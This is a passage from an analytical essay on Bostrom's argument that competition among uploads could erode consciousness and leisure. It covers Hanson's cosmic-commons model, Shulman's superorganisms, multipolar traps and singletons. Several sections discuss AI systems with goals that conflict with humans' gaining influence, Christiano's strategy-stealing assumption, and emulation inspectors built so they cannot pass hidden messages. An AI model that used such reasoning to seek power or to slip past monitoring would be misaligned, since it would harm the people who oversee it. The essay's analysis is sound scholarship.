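The loss of consciousness might be gradual. Bostrom and Shulman think that awareness can vary in scope, from a fully alert human's to a drowsy mouse's. Competition might therefore produce a society of dimly aware minds long before it produced one with no experience at all, or the decline might stop there if a little awareness remained useful. An upload with only one valued feature left would have no selfish reason to trade it for more copies, since the copies would contain nothing it valued, but by then it would be competing with others that had already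 given that feature up.

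## Shrinking share or extinction: what property rights can protect

An upload that refuses every such trade keeps what it values, at least for a while, but uploads that accepted could outcompete it. Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which this could happen. Eudaemonic agents might lose everything they own and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

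In an invented example, a eudaemonic group starts with the same wealth as a group of fitness-maximisers, agents that give up whatever doesn't help them spread or grow. The eudaemonic group spends part of its income on music and friends, so its wealth grows by 2 percent a year, while its rivals' wealth grows by 5 percent. After 100 years, the eudaemonic group has about seven times its starting wealth but only about 5 percent of the total, because its rivals have about 131 times theirs. If the eudaemonic group also loses 3 percent of its wealth a year to theft, or to laws its rivals lobbied for, its holdings shrink by about 1 percent a year. It then has about a third of its starting wealth after a century, and about half of 1 percent after five centuries.

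Property rights can therefore fail without collapsing. A legal system that protects 97 percent of the group's wealth each year would still slowly ruin the group, because it would lose 3 percent a year and grow by only 2 percent.

### Whether a small share is a disaster

Bostrom counts the outcome as a disaster even if fitness-maximisers steal nothing from eudaemonic agents, because of the lost opportunity. He compares the fitness-maximisers to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter, which eudaemonic agents could have used for something more meaningful. Strictly enforced property rights would protect only what those agents already owned. They might claim some new territory, but their more efficient rivals would get to most of it first. This outcome fits Bostrom's 2002 definition of a whimper, which includes a future that realises what we value to only "a minuscule degree of what could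 have been achieved".

For example, suppose each group owns one star system and 98 others are unclaimed. If the eudaemonic group claims five and its rivals claim the remaining 93, it ends up with six times what it had, and no one has taken its property. Bostrom's complaint is about the 93 systems that went to the rivals.

However, a falling share isn't bad in itself. Bostrom writes later in the paper that the goal is to maximise the total resources eudaemonic agents possess, or at least to keep that total above zero. Agents without valuable lives could help if they made the whole economy larger, and he mentions robots that own property but feel nothing. In the growth example, trade with the faster group might be why the slower group grows by 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent. At 1 percent, it would have ended up with less than three times its starting wealth. The rivals do harm when they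 take scarce resources the eudaemonic group would otherwise have used. New inventions might account for most growth over one century, but matter and energy are limited, so who claims them first matters more in the long run.

How bad the loss would be also depends on how value increases with resources. If twice the resources support twice as many good lives, and each life counts equally, then keeping 5 percent of the resources means losing 95 percent of the possible value. Someone who thinks one flourishing civilisation already contains most of what makes a future good would regret the loss much less, since 5 percent of a galaxy is far more than humanity has ever had.

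### Why markets might not protect what people value

Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents could do without special protection, and gives three reasons to doubt that people's willingness to pay for eudaemonic lives would be enough. He compares such a life to consumption, and the efficient, joyless enterprises that could pay for it to investment. Governments see no special need to tax investment so that people will consume more, because people can decide for themselves how much to save. Similarly, people who value conscious, playful lives should be willing to pay for them.

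Property rights may be imperfect. Fitness-maximisers who became very powerful might seize everything in a coup, commit many small robberies or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects their more productive rivals to gain more than they lose. He says little to support this. Productive people do not always win political contests, and a large group of poorer voters can tax a rich minority. But that would protect eudaemonic agents only while they outnumbered their rivals, who make more copies of themselves.

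Values may also change. For the eudaemonic type to last, its original members would have to live on without changing their preferences, or reproduce almost entirely in ways that pass those preferences on undiluted. If some of them became fitness-maximisers, at least as many would have to change back. In the growth example, if the owners of 3 percent of the group's wealth lost interest in a eudaemonic life each year, the group's holdings would fall to the same third after a century as they would through theft. Property law can't prevent this because it doesn't stop owners from changing their preferences.

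According to *On Evolved Values* (2021), a post on Hanson's blog, the conditions under which selection supports a given set of values may be hard to maintain for long. A commenter agreed that evolution would eventually produce beings that consciously try to maximise their long-run fitness, but was less gloomy about it because natural selection also produced the instincts we like.

Bostrom's remaining reason is the free-rider problem. Many people might want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but one person's contribution would make almost no difference. If every $100 paid into what Bostrom calls a "eudaemonics conservation fund" were worth one cent to each of a million people, the payment would do $10,000 worth of good but return only a cent to the donor. Nobody would pay, and the eudaemonic type would disappear, even though all of them would have preferred that everyone contribute.

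This problem arises when people want such lives to exist in general. It doesn't stop a very long-lived upload from paying for its own music, because the upload gets the whole benefit. Theft and changes in its own values are greater dangers for such an upload.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Property rights offer even less protection where nobody owns anything yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled how colonists would spread between the stars if each star belonged to whoever reached it first. He wanted to help astronomers decide which signs of alien civilisations to look for, and he also hoped to learn something about our own descendants. He thanks Bostrom and Chislenko for comments, and Bostrom later cited the paper when discussing the race for unclaimed resources.

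In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows a colony that launches more seeds towards other oases. Hanson assumes that colonists want different things, that they act independently, and that no one enforces claims to empty oases. Enforcement would be especially hard against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

A colony that has gathered resources R uses a fixed amount F for a launching facility and C for each seed, so it can launch N = (R − F)/C seeds. Many will break down or hit dust on the way. If one in every A seeds survives, each colony founds G = N/A new colonies on average. Its lineage advances at speed x/T, where x is the distance between stops and T is the time from one landing to the next. The lineage at the front of the expansion has the highest speed it can sustain without dying out, so it maximises x/T while keeping G at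 1 or more.

At that maximum, G is exactly 1, meaning that an average of one seed per colony survives. If two survived, the colony could have overtaken the others by launching sooner or aiming further away and accepting heavier losses. A colony at the front might therefore launch a million seeds and expect one to survive. All the growth at each oasis goes into replacing what the colonists lose on the way to the next.

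Hanson also shows how much colonists would sacrifice for sturdier seeds. When the risk per light-year is constant, A grows exponentially with distance, and halving the risk reduces A to its square root. If only one in a trillion ordinary seeds would survive a journey, halving the risk would raise that to one in a million, and halving it again would raise it to one in a thousand. The colonists should be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources per seed for the first improvement. Anyone at the front who spent resources on art would fall behind a rival who spent them on shielding.

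Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values still chase the front, so they build few lasting civilisations and abandon anything that would take too long to exploit.

The race need not begin soon, because in the model colonists do best to stay at home until local growth starts to slow. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a book chapter that restates the model in plain language, Hanson adds that a home system that is still growing and inventing could send richer, better-equipped expeditions to overrun colonists who broke the rules. Once technology stops improving, later expeditions could not catch the colonists who left first.

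In 2008 Hanson estimated only that his model's assumptions had at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. Selection at the settlement front also needs many rounds of settlement. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts Hanson's many generations of short hops with a model of long-range colonisation that takes only a few generations. Crossing 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations in hops of 10 light-years, but only a hundred in hops of 100 million light-years. In his chapter, Hanson rules out the longer hops by assuming that no seed can reliably travel even a million light-years in one trip.

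### Spreading first and enjoying it later

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman (2012) imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive as the Locusts, because they could spread nearly as fast as possible and put off producing welfare until they had reached the most distant galaxies.

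The Eudaimonians' probes would need to carry instructions for what to do later. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI system, star maps and a large store of technical knowledge, so Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might increase its data by one part in a billion. The data are only a small part of the probe's mass, so the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which would matter far less than random differences in the spacing of stars.

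Even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive if territory were endless, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and claim nearly everything beyond them. But distant galaxies are receding as the universe expands, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years, and the race has to end. As it nears its end, burning resources for extra speed gains less and less, so the Eudaimonians can stop. Shulman notes that an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe that belonged entirely to them.

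A commenter who appears to be Hanson agreed that this could work for anyone who controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Hanson had already accepted part of the argument in his 2008 chapter. Colonists can stay competitive at the front for a long time even if they occasionally leave a few resources behind for settlers who will never rejoin the race, because selection works against this only weakly. Travel between stars takes so many resources that invading even a moderately developed oasis would use more than it gained, so the first settlers could keep it. But Hanson also thinks the settlers' way of life could be fairly arbitrary, because competition at the front hardly affects it. Humane values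 could therefore survive in an oasis, but they would have no special advantage. Someone would have to give the probes those values before launch, and the probes' lineage would have to keep up at the front.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a more general version of the reply. It concerns competition between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI might use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources and power they could later use for any purpose. If fitness-maximisers reinvest everything, for instance, eudaemonic agents can do the same and decide later how to spend their gains. Christiano offers this as an assumption to use in other arguments,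 and his post describes several ways it could fail.

How much of its share a group loses by spending on present enjoyment then depends on whether it does so once or every year. If a group that owns half the world's wealth spends half of what it has and invests the rest as well as its rivals do, its share falls to a third and stays there. The group in the earlier example gave up three percentage points of growth every year, and its share fell to 5 percent within a century. Christiano expects people who care less about the distant future to give their rivals only a one-time advantage. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value.

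### How long patience can last

Theft could cancel most of the benefit of waiting. A group that invests everything at 5 percent a year but loses 3 percent a year to robbery has about six times its starting wealth after a century. That is slightly less than the eudaemonic group would have if it enjoyed itself throughout and nobody robbed it. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only where property is fairly secure. Distance may provide that security between stars, if Hanson is right that defence takes few resources there, though he thinks long-range weapons might destroy an oasis that no one could conquer. Neighbours on Earth, or uploads on the same computer network, don't have distance to protect them.

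Changes in values are a greater problem for patient societies than for probes. Shulman points out that error-correcting codes can keep a probe's instructions intact, and the probe doesn't need to learn to like anything new. But a society of uploads keeps learning and enhancing itself. Bostrom thinks that reliably preventing new fitness-maximisers might require a "fossilized world", with no personal experimentation or social change, and he doesn't want to live in one. A group that worked without pause for a century would also have to still want music at the end, and by then some of its members might have come to care about growth for its own sake.

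People can also make mistakes. Wei Dai argued that humans may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it from an AI. Christiano himself worries that people will hand their resources to an AI with different goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Even if nobody's values changed, selection would continue among the patient agents. Those who stopped investing to enjoy their wealth after 100 years would then own a falling share, while those who waited 200 years would gain on them. Shulman avoids this by having everyone stop at the same point, when no reachable territory is left to claim. An economy on one planet has no obvious equivalent, since competitors can keep improving their products or trying to take one another's customers. Bostrom mentions that some eudaemonic agents might survive only by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed", and a patient investor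 who can never safely stop is in that position.

In an earlier post, from 2013, Christiano was more optimistic about selection. He argued that each generation creates the next according to its own values, so the people who care most about the future will have a disproportionate effect on it. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of that post, concludes that there is no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future, because so many unknown factors will interact. Patience is also not a sign of humane values, since an agent that cares only about spreading never wants to stop and spend, and so is as patient as any agent could be.

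Patience also does not help an upload whose wage barely covers its hardware, because it has nothing to invest. Only agents who own capital before wages fall to subsistence can follow the strategy.

### Surviving by joining the winners

If property rights collapsed altogether, eudaemonic agents would seem certain to lose, because in ecology, when two kinds of organism need the same resources, the less efficient kind usually dies out. Bostrom explains why a war over resources might end differently. Uploads, unlike plants and animals, could negotiate, and there is no reason to expect all the eudaemonic agents to fight on one side and all the fitness-maximisers on the other. Alliances would probably be mixed and might shift during the conflict.

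Advanced agents might also be able to make promises they could not break. Human allies can desert one another after winning, but an upload might let others scan its mind and alter its motives so that it stayed loyal permanently. As war broke out, rival coalitions would compete for uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents could offer their support in return for lasting protection. If their side won, their allies would be unable to abandon them, and they could remain safe forever.

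This depends on having something to offer. Suppose two coalitions each control 45 percent of the world's resources and eudaemonic agents control the other 10 percent. Either coalition could win with the eudaemonic agents' help, so these agents could demand good terms. If they held only a quarter of 1 percent, roughly their share after a century of theft in the earlier example, they would affect the outcome only if the two coalitions were almost exactly equal. An agent that expects to weaken should therefore bargain early, while its support still matters.

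The commitments must also bind the stronger side. An alliance that altered its weaker members' motives but left its leaders free to change their minds would control those members rather than protect them. If the technology worked on everyone, it might also reduce the danger that values will change, since an upload that can make its loyalty permanent could perhaps do the same for its love of music.

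Bostrom doesn't recommend this route. The fighting would waste resources on weapons and security, kill some of the participants and destroy opportunities to cooperate. Eudaemonic agents who joined the losing side might not survive. He also makes what he admits is a substantial assumption, that nobody uses a weapon capable of killing everyone. Even the winners would have to stop competition within their own alliance from producing a group strong enough to overturn the agreement. An alliance that managed this would already be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom thinks creating one without a war would be safer and use fewer resources.

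## Why restraint needs coordination: multipolar traps and the singleton

Eudaemonic agents who can't outproduce their rivals could try to change the competition itself. Bostrom first answers two objections to trying. Fitness-maximisers wouldn't deserve to win just because they can, since a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals and its victory still wouldn't be a good thing. Nor does evolutionary theory make the outcome inevitable, because what evolution favours depends on conditions that people can change.

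He sees only two ways to do it. People could stop fitness-maximisers from arising, or change the rewards to favour a eudaemonic life.

### Why prevention fails

Random mutation is relatively easy to prevent. Uploads can check their copies for errors, and engineers could encrypt the control systems of self-replicating machines so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. Even biological parents could scan embryos for unwanted mutations. But minds also change as they learn and mature, and uploads that share modules may combine them in new ways, with results nobody predicted. Preventing all these changes might require the static, "fossilized" society that Bostrom doesn't want.

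Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today already have a fitness-maximiser's preferences. They would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about. He reserves prevention for cases where the harm is clear and the remedy is acceptable and requires little sacrifice. His example is a law against building powerful artificial intelligences whose goals are hostile to human values.

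### Taxing the competitors

Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already affect who leaves descendants, so a society's rules partly define which types are strong. Bostrom therefore objects to describing a policy that favours eudaemonic agents as help for the weak.

Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds to banning outsourcing, which would be the crudest policy. A ban would be expensive because the scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. With taxes and subsidies, uploads would still outsource the tasks where it helps most.

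Suppose an upload that does its own thinking produces 100 a year, and one that outsources produces 110. Taxing the outsourcer's output at rate t leaves it with 110 × (1 − t), which equals 100 when t is 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. More generally, a tax of g/(1 + g) cancels a productivity gain of g. At 9.1 percent, an upload would still outsource a task if doing so made it 50 percent more productive, but a ban would stop that too.

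The tax rate can be lower if the government gives the revenue to the eudaemonic uploads. The rate that equalizes incomes is then 9.1 percent times the eudaemonic share of the population. If that share is a half, the rate is about 4.5 percent. If it is a tenth, the rate is 0.9 percent. Each outsourcer then pays 1 and keeps 109, and the payments from nine outsourcers raise one eudaemonic upload's income from 100 to 109.

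Protecting a small niche takes few resources. Bostrom is concerned only about competitors that would shrink the total room for eudaemonic agents, and he doesn't ask for every niche to favour them.

This policy would be hard to administer, though, because a tax office would have to recognise a eudaemonic mind, and an upload might claim the subsidy by taking up a token hobby. The policy could also be unfair. The outsourcers in one of Bostrom's scenarios may feel nothing, but the workers in All-Work-And-No-Fun are conscious, and a separate tax code would penalise them for how they choose to live.

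### Why one power cannot do it alone

A tax only moves money between citizens. A country pays for the policy through the output that its eudaemonic citizens forgo.

In a simple example, two powers start with equal wealth, and each grows at a rate proportional to its output per upload. In one, everybody outsources and produces 110, while in the other the tax is just high enough that nobody outsources, and everybody produces 100. After about 66 of its own doubling times, the restrained power will own only 1 percent of their combined wealth. This takes about a century if its economy doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, or five years if it doubles every four weeks. A power that supports only a eudaemonic tenth of its population produces 109 per upload and still falls behind, though ten times more slowly.

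Bostrom argues that selection would "reemerge at a higher level". A government can control competition among its own citizens, but it still competes with other governments, and those that don't subsidise things humans value, such as music, do better. Eventually the governments that do subsidise them become marginal, die out or repeal their policies.

He allows an exception for policies that also make the power as productive as possible, since these cause no disadvantage. Rest and play are therefore safe anywhere if they raise productivity enough to make up for the lost working time. One might add that a pleasant country could attract talented immigrants, though this helps less among uploads than among humans. An upload that emigrates can leave a copy behind, and the rival power needs only a few people willing to stay and work.

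The powers face a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one power's payoff for each combination of choices, and the other's payoffs are symmetrical.

| This power's choice | The other restrains itself | The other competes |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain itself | 3 | 1 |
| Compete | 4 | 2 |

Each power does better by competing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other competes. But if both compete, each gets 2, when both could have held back and gotten 3. An authority that fined a power more than 1 for competing would make restraint the better choice in every case, and it would rarely need to collect the fine.

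Repeated play can sometimes replace the authority. Suppose the two powers play every year, and each threatens to compete forever if the other does. Cheating gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so restraint holds as long as each power values next year's payoffs at least half as much as this year's. But this assumes the game stays the same from year to year. If a year of cheating gives one power a lasting lead in growth, the other may soon be too weak to punish it. Fast economic growth therefore makes informal restraint harder to sustain and its failure more damaging.

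### From uploads to Moloch

Most readers know this structure as the multipolar trap, the name Alexander (2014) gave it in *Meditations on Moloch*. The essay is built around an Allen Ginsberg poem that addresses modern civilisation as Moloch, an ancient Carthaginian demon. Alexander finds the image useful because treating the system as a person makes it obvious how unlike a person it is, since nobody is in charge of it.

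In his example of a polluted lake, a thousand companies each run a fish farm that would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm installs one, each earns $700. Then a farmer named Steve switches his off. He earns $999, and the others earn $699. Others notice and copy him. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve earns $600, less than the $700 he made when everyone filtered, and those who still filter earn $300.

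Steve now proposes a pact. Everybody signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact begins to fall apart. A selfish farmer wants a pact to exist but would rather stay outside it. The pact would hold if it bound everyone and fined each unfiltered farm more than $299 a month, the amount a farmer gains by being the first to stop filtering.

*Notes From Moloch* quotes Alexander's general rule for such cases, which is that in a competition for some goal X, an opportunity arises to sacrifice another value for more X. Those who take it prosper, and the others die out or follow. Everyone ends up about as competitive relative to the others as before, but the sacrificed value is gone. This is the same process as in Bostrom's account of play and leisure, but without uploads. It applies to arms races, to politicians seeking election and to scientists competing for attention.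 It also doesn't require one population to replace another, since the same people can change what they do.

Alexander wrote the essay in the month he was reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and took a good deal from it, including the society of economic miracles with nobody there to enjoy them. He also credits Bostrom with the idea of a "dictatorless dystopia", which lasts even though every citizen hates it. In Alexander's version, a country has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises it or fails to enforce it. If all citizens expect the rules to be enforced, each is safest obeying them.

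An important difference from the lake is that nobody in that country ever profits from the shocks, whereas Steve profits by polluting, at least at first. The citizens also coordinate extremely well, since they all punish the same offence, but they have coordinated on a terrible rule and can't safely arrange to abandon it.

Alexander also explained why life isn't already much worse. Resources are sometimes abundant enough that nobody has to sacrifice everything to survive. Bodies have physical limits, so even a ruthless slave owner has to let his workers eat and sleep. Competitors often win by giving people what they want, as firms do when they sell good products. People can also coordinate. He expects technology to weaken all of these protections except coordination, which it might strengthen. His remedy is a superintelligent "Gardener" that looks after human values everywhere, a form of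 Bostrom's singleton.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that kindness can win with only small changes to his assumptions, such as making people 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. Direct concern for others would not be enough at that level. If a fish farmer values each dollar a neighbour gains at five cents, running his filter is worth about $51 a month to him but costs $300. He would have to value each of those dollars at 30 cents to make the filter worth running. A little decency could do more if it made farmers willing to shun or fine cheaters, as real communities often do.

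Among uploads, however, selection would also act on decency. Unlike farmers, uploads could multiply according to last month's profit, so a selfish upload that earned more could run more copies. Kindness could survive only if the kind uploads coordinated to penalise the selfish ones enough to remove their advantage.

### The singleton

Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run, because it has no outside competitors. It could therefore produce less than it is able to without losing ground to rivals. If the restrained power in the earlier example were the only power, producing 100 instead of 110 would only make it poorer.

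It need not be a government. Bostrom's examples are:

- a democratic world government
- a world dictatorship
- a friendly and overwhelmingly powerful machine
- a stable alliance of leading powers
- a moral code that nearly everyone shares and that provides for its own enforcement

A singleton must be able to solve its own coordination problems, but it can otherwise be minimal, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it. It could permit experiments and new ways of life, since it could still intervene if one of them became dangerous.

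Bostrom thinks that better surveillance or lie detection could help a singleton to form, because parties to an agreement could check on one another. Political initiatives might also create one gradually, or quickly after a series of disasters that showed the drawbacks of a divided world. He warns against judging the prospects by current affairs, and points to a long historical trend towards larger-scale political integration. The trend is real, but it is weak evidence about whether states will unite into one, because larger states often formed when they had rivals to fight, and a world state would have none.

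Distance is a harder problem, because a singleton that settles the galaxy can't quickly punish colonists thousands of light-years away. Bostrom suggests giving every colonising probe a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law requiring the probe to pass that desire on. As technology improved, the singleton would demand stricter checks, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

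The probability that a new colony defects would have to fall faster than the number of colonies grew. Suppose the number of new colonies doubles each generation, starting from one, and the first has a one in a thousand chance of defecting. If the chance for each colony halves every generation, the expected number of new defectors stays at 0.001 per generation, and a defection becomes very likely over a few thousand generations. If the chance instead falls to a quarter of its previous value each generation, the expected total over all time is only 0.002. Bostrom also notes that a singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until it had the technology to keep control.

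A singleton might still meet a rival it did not create, such as an alien civilisation, though Bostrom thinks this is very unlikely to happen any time soon. A singleton that had spent a million years favouring art over growth would be in a worse position if they met.

### Whether a treaty would be enough

Countries already restrain themselves in some areas without a world government. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom writes that imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a few violations do little harm, but that a single breach could end humanity if it involved destructive nanobots that replicate in the wild.

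Evolutionary erosion falls between these cases. An illegal firm staffed by tireless copies does almost no damage in its first week, but it grows. The rest of the world has time to respond if somebody is watching and the law-abiding powers are still stronger when they act.

A coalition could also make refusal unprofitable. Suppose an outsider gains 10 percent by outsourcing and sells half of its output to the coalition. A tariff of about 18 percent on those sales would cancel the gain, if the outsider bore all of it. As the outsider grew, it would trade more at home and the tariff would matter less, so the coalition would have to act early.

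Forming the coalition may be difficult even if everyone would benefit. Bostrom warns that strategic bargaining could make it impossible to buy the agreement of every irresponsible party. For example, if a treaty is worth 1 unit to each of 100 powers, but only when all of them sign, the last to sign can demand almost all of the others' gains, so each has a reason to wait. A treaty that still works without a few of the powers avoids this problem, and the tariff makes such a treaty more plausible.

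In the same paper, Bostrom argues that a coalition might have to use force as a last resort against a country that refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology. He doesn't extend this argument to evolutionary erosion, and a danger that develops so slowly would be a weaker justification for preemptive war. He makes a more modest recommendation, that states gradually stop seeking security through unilateral strength and build an international system that can prevent arms races.

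If that system worked, Bostrom could call it a singleton, since his definition includes stable alliances. This makes his claim that only a singleton can control evolution easier to defend than it first appears, but it also means the claim rules out less. The claim excludes a world in which some powers protect what they value and have no influence over the rest. Most of the practical disagreement is about whether the common authority needs an army and a parliament or only a narrow agreement on taxing outsourcing, with inspectors to enforce it, and the claim doesn't settle that.

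### Evolution inside the singleton

A singleton would have no outside rivals, but ministries, parties, firms and families of copies would still compete within it, and some would compete for control of it. An official who cares only about office has an advantage over one who also makes time to play the piano. If officials who care only about office take over, they can abolish the taxes that held back agents like themselves.

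Bostrom recognises this and suggests separate tax codes for the two types, perhaps combined with a ban on creating the most dangerous agents. Such a ban is a limited form of the prevention he rejected as a complete solution, though it should be easier with one authority and no foreign country for the banned types to move to.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* points out that the authority needn't be perfect. A galactic federation could tolerate some drift in values and even some rebels, as long as they were too few or too weak to threaten it. But a type that keeps growing faster than the rest will eventually take over, however rare it is at first, so the federation could safely ignore a small group of rebels only if it made sure the group wasn't outgrowing everyone else.

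Somebody has to keep wanting to watch for that, possibly for millions of years. A constitution can require inspections, but the inspectors' values might drift too.

### Permanent oppression

Bostrom concedes that a singleton could reduce some risks but increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes "global and permanent". His 2002 paper had already described two versions of this danger. In a "crunch", a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and stops humanity from developing further. In a "shriek", an intolerant world government allows development but realises only a small part of the good that was possible. A few people might bring about the second outcome if they controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals.

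These dangers come from the same property that makes a singleton useful, its lack of rivals. It can subsidise music or persecute heretics for a billion years without falling behind. In a divided world, a government that wastes its people's talents tends to lose ground to others, and its subjects may be able to escape abroad. Surveillance that lets treaty partners trust each other would also help a tyrant find conspirators.

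Tyranny also doesn't require a tyrant. One of Bostrom's possible singletons is a moral code with provisions for its own enforcement, which also fairly describes Alexander's country of electric shocks. Alexander recognizes that perfect coordination by a central power risks producing a Stalin, which is partly why he wants the Gardener to be a machine that shares human values. This shifts the burden of preventing tyranny to whoever builds the machine.

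Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that evolutionary erosion has a 30 percent chance of ruining a divided world. A singleton with a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would be safer if it was otherwise certain to prevent erosion. But if a benign singleton still had a 25 percent chance of losing control of its internal evolution, the total risk would be 40 percent, and the divided world would be safer. Supporters of a singleton therefore have to show both that it would be humane and that it would prevent erosion.

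The two mistakes also leave different amounts of time for correction. A divided world can still unite later, unless it has spread too far across space or its members have lost the values that would make them want to, but a world united under a stable tyranny may never escape it. This favours waiting, and Bostrom likewise declines to conclude from his argument that people should promote a singleton now.

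### Superorganisms

Uploads might make a singleton much easier to create. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The abstract of his January 2010 Oxford talk on the idea, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compares such groups to social insects.

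The main advantage of superorganisms is that their members don't object to deletion, so a firm can keep restarting them from a rested saved state, like the surgeon in Alexander's example. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour. A superorganism can also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of its copies, keep the best results and delete the rest. It can profit from these improvements without relying on copyright law, because its members won't flood the market with copies of themselves.

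The members could be willing to die without being coerced. Some people already think survival consists in psychological continuity, and on that view losing a day-old copy is like forgetting a day. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. Other members might sacrifice themselves for a cause, as soldiers do. An upload that cared only about its own future copies would still want them to care about each other, because it would care about all of them.

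Shulman expects the same pressure between countries. Regulations could protect self-concerned uploads, but a country without such regulations might grow so fast that it soon had most of the world's economic and military power. It might also be more willing to go to war. He imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Self-concerned individuals would consider this a catastrophe, since each would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism would consider the losses routine, since it could replace them from saved copies.

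So far, this is Bostrom's scenario with groups as the competitors. The new claim is that superorganisms could also help prevent it. Their members share the same values, which can be tested through psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the members' software. Those values have no time to drift if the group replaces each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with such copies, and even assign one to oversee each resident.

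Two governments that distrust each other could also use the technique to enforce a treaty. Joint teams, with copies from both sides, would inspect each country for violations. An open program would protect the inspectors from tampering, and both sides could see what the inspectors saw. Inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would leave no room for hidden codes. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently. Regularly returning the inspectors to their saved states would erase any secrets they had learned, so each country could admit the other's inspectors without revealing information useful for an attack. The arrangement could grow into a global singleton by adding more members.

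This answers part of the objection about internal evolution, because a saved mind cannot drift. But it would preserve mistakes too. Shulman says the same system could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He concludes that superorganisms reduce the risk from unrestrained competition but increase the risk of a singleton with bad values. The security would also depend on creating and deleting enormous numbers of short-lived people, which many would consider a serious wrong even if all of those people agreed to it.

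Hanson is doubtful, observing in his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that winning organisations usually enforce shared values only on small scales. Values are more uniform in one animal's brain than in a species, and in a firm than in a nation. If that is the general pattern, a world-sized group with one set of values would be an extraordinary exception. He thinks Shulman has shown, at most, that groups of uploads would be somewhat larger than human ones.

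He gives several reasons why sharing values is difficult and has drawbacks. The parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, and their values may change with the rest of their minds. It may not be possible to store values in a small, separate file that every part can use. Copies that always go back to a single original can't keep what they learned in different jobs, so the best all-round copy may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Human minds already fit well into loyal teams, and making them even more loyal might make them less mentally agile.

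Hanson also thinks that uploads could get most of the gains more easily through property rights, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. People who would accept such terms peacefully are probably much easier to find than people devoted to a superorganism. Society would need property rights anyway, to stop one family of copies from stealing from or enslaving another.

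This argument favors letting many agents compete under common rules, and it gives good reason to doubt that an economy of uploads would merge into one superorganism on its own. It gives less reason to doubt that coordination is needed. Contracts and trade help uploads produce, but they don't make leisure or consciousness profitable. Someone must also set the common rules, and if separate governments do, those governments compete with one another.

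The joint inspections also require much less than the arrangement Hanson attacks. Only the inspectors would need to share their values, while specialists could run the economy. Hanson's point about learning still applies to the inspectors, since one who returns to the same saved state every evening forgets the tricks smugglers used that day. A treaty could let inspectors keep what they learned after both sides had examined it, though this would slow the work and risk some drift.

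Timing may be the greatest difficulty with Shulman's proposal. He thinks uploads would try to form a singleton if they could, to escape the pressure to make ever riskier changes to their own minds. But they would already be under that pressure while they negotiated, and the uploads best placed to build a singleton might by then have lost much of what humans value. He therefore suggests choosing and raising the first emulations carefully, so that any later singleton inherits humane values. This would work only if the people choosing them cared more about those values than about productivity, just when the most productive workers were about to become extremely valuable.

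## From competing uploads to gradual disempowerment by AI

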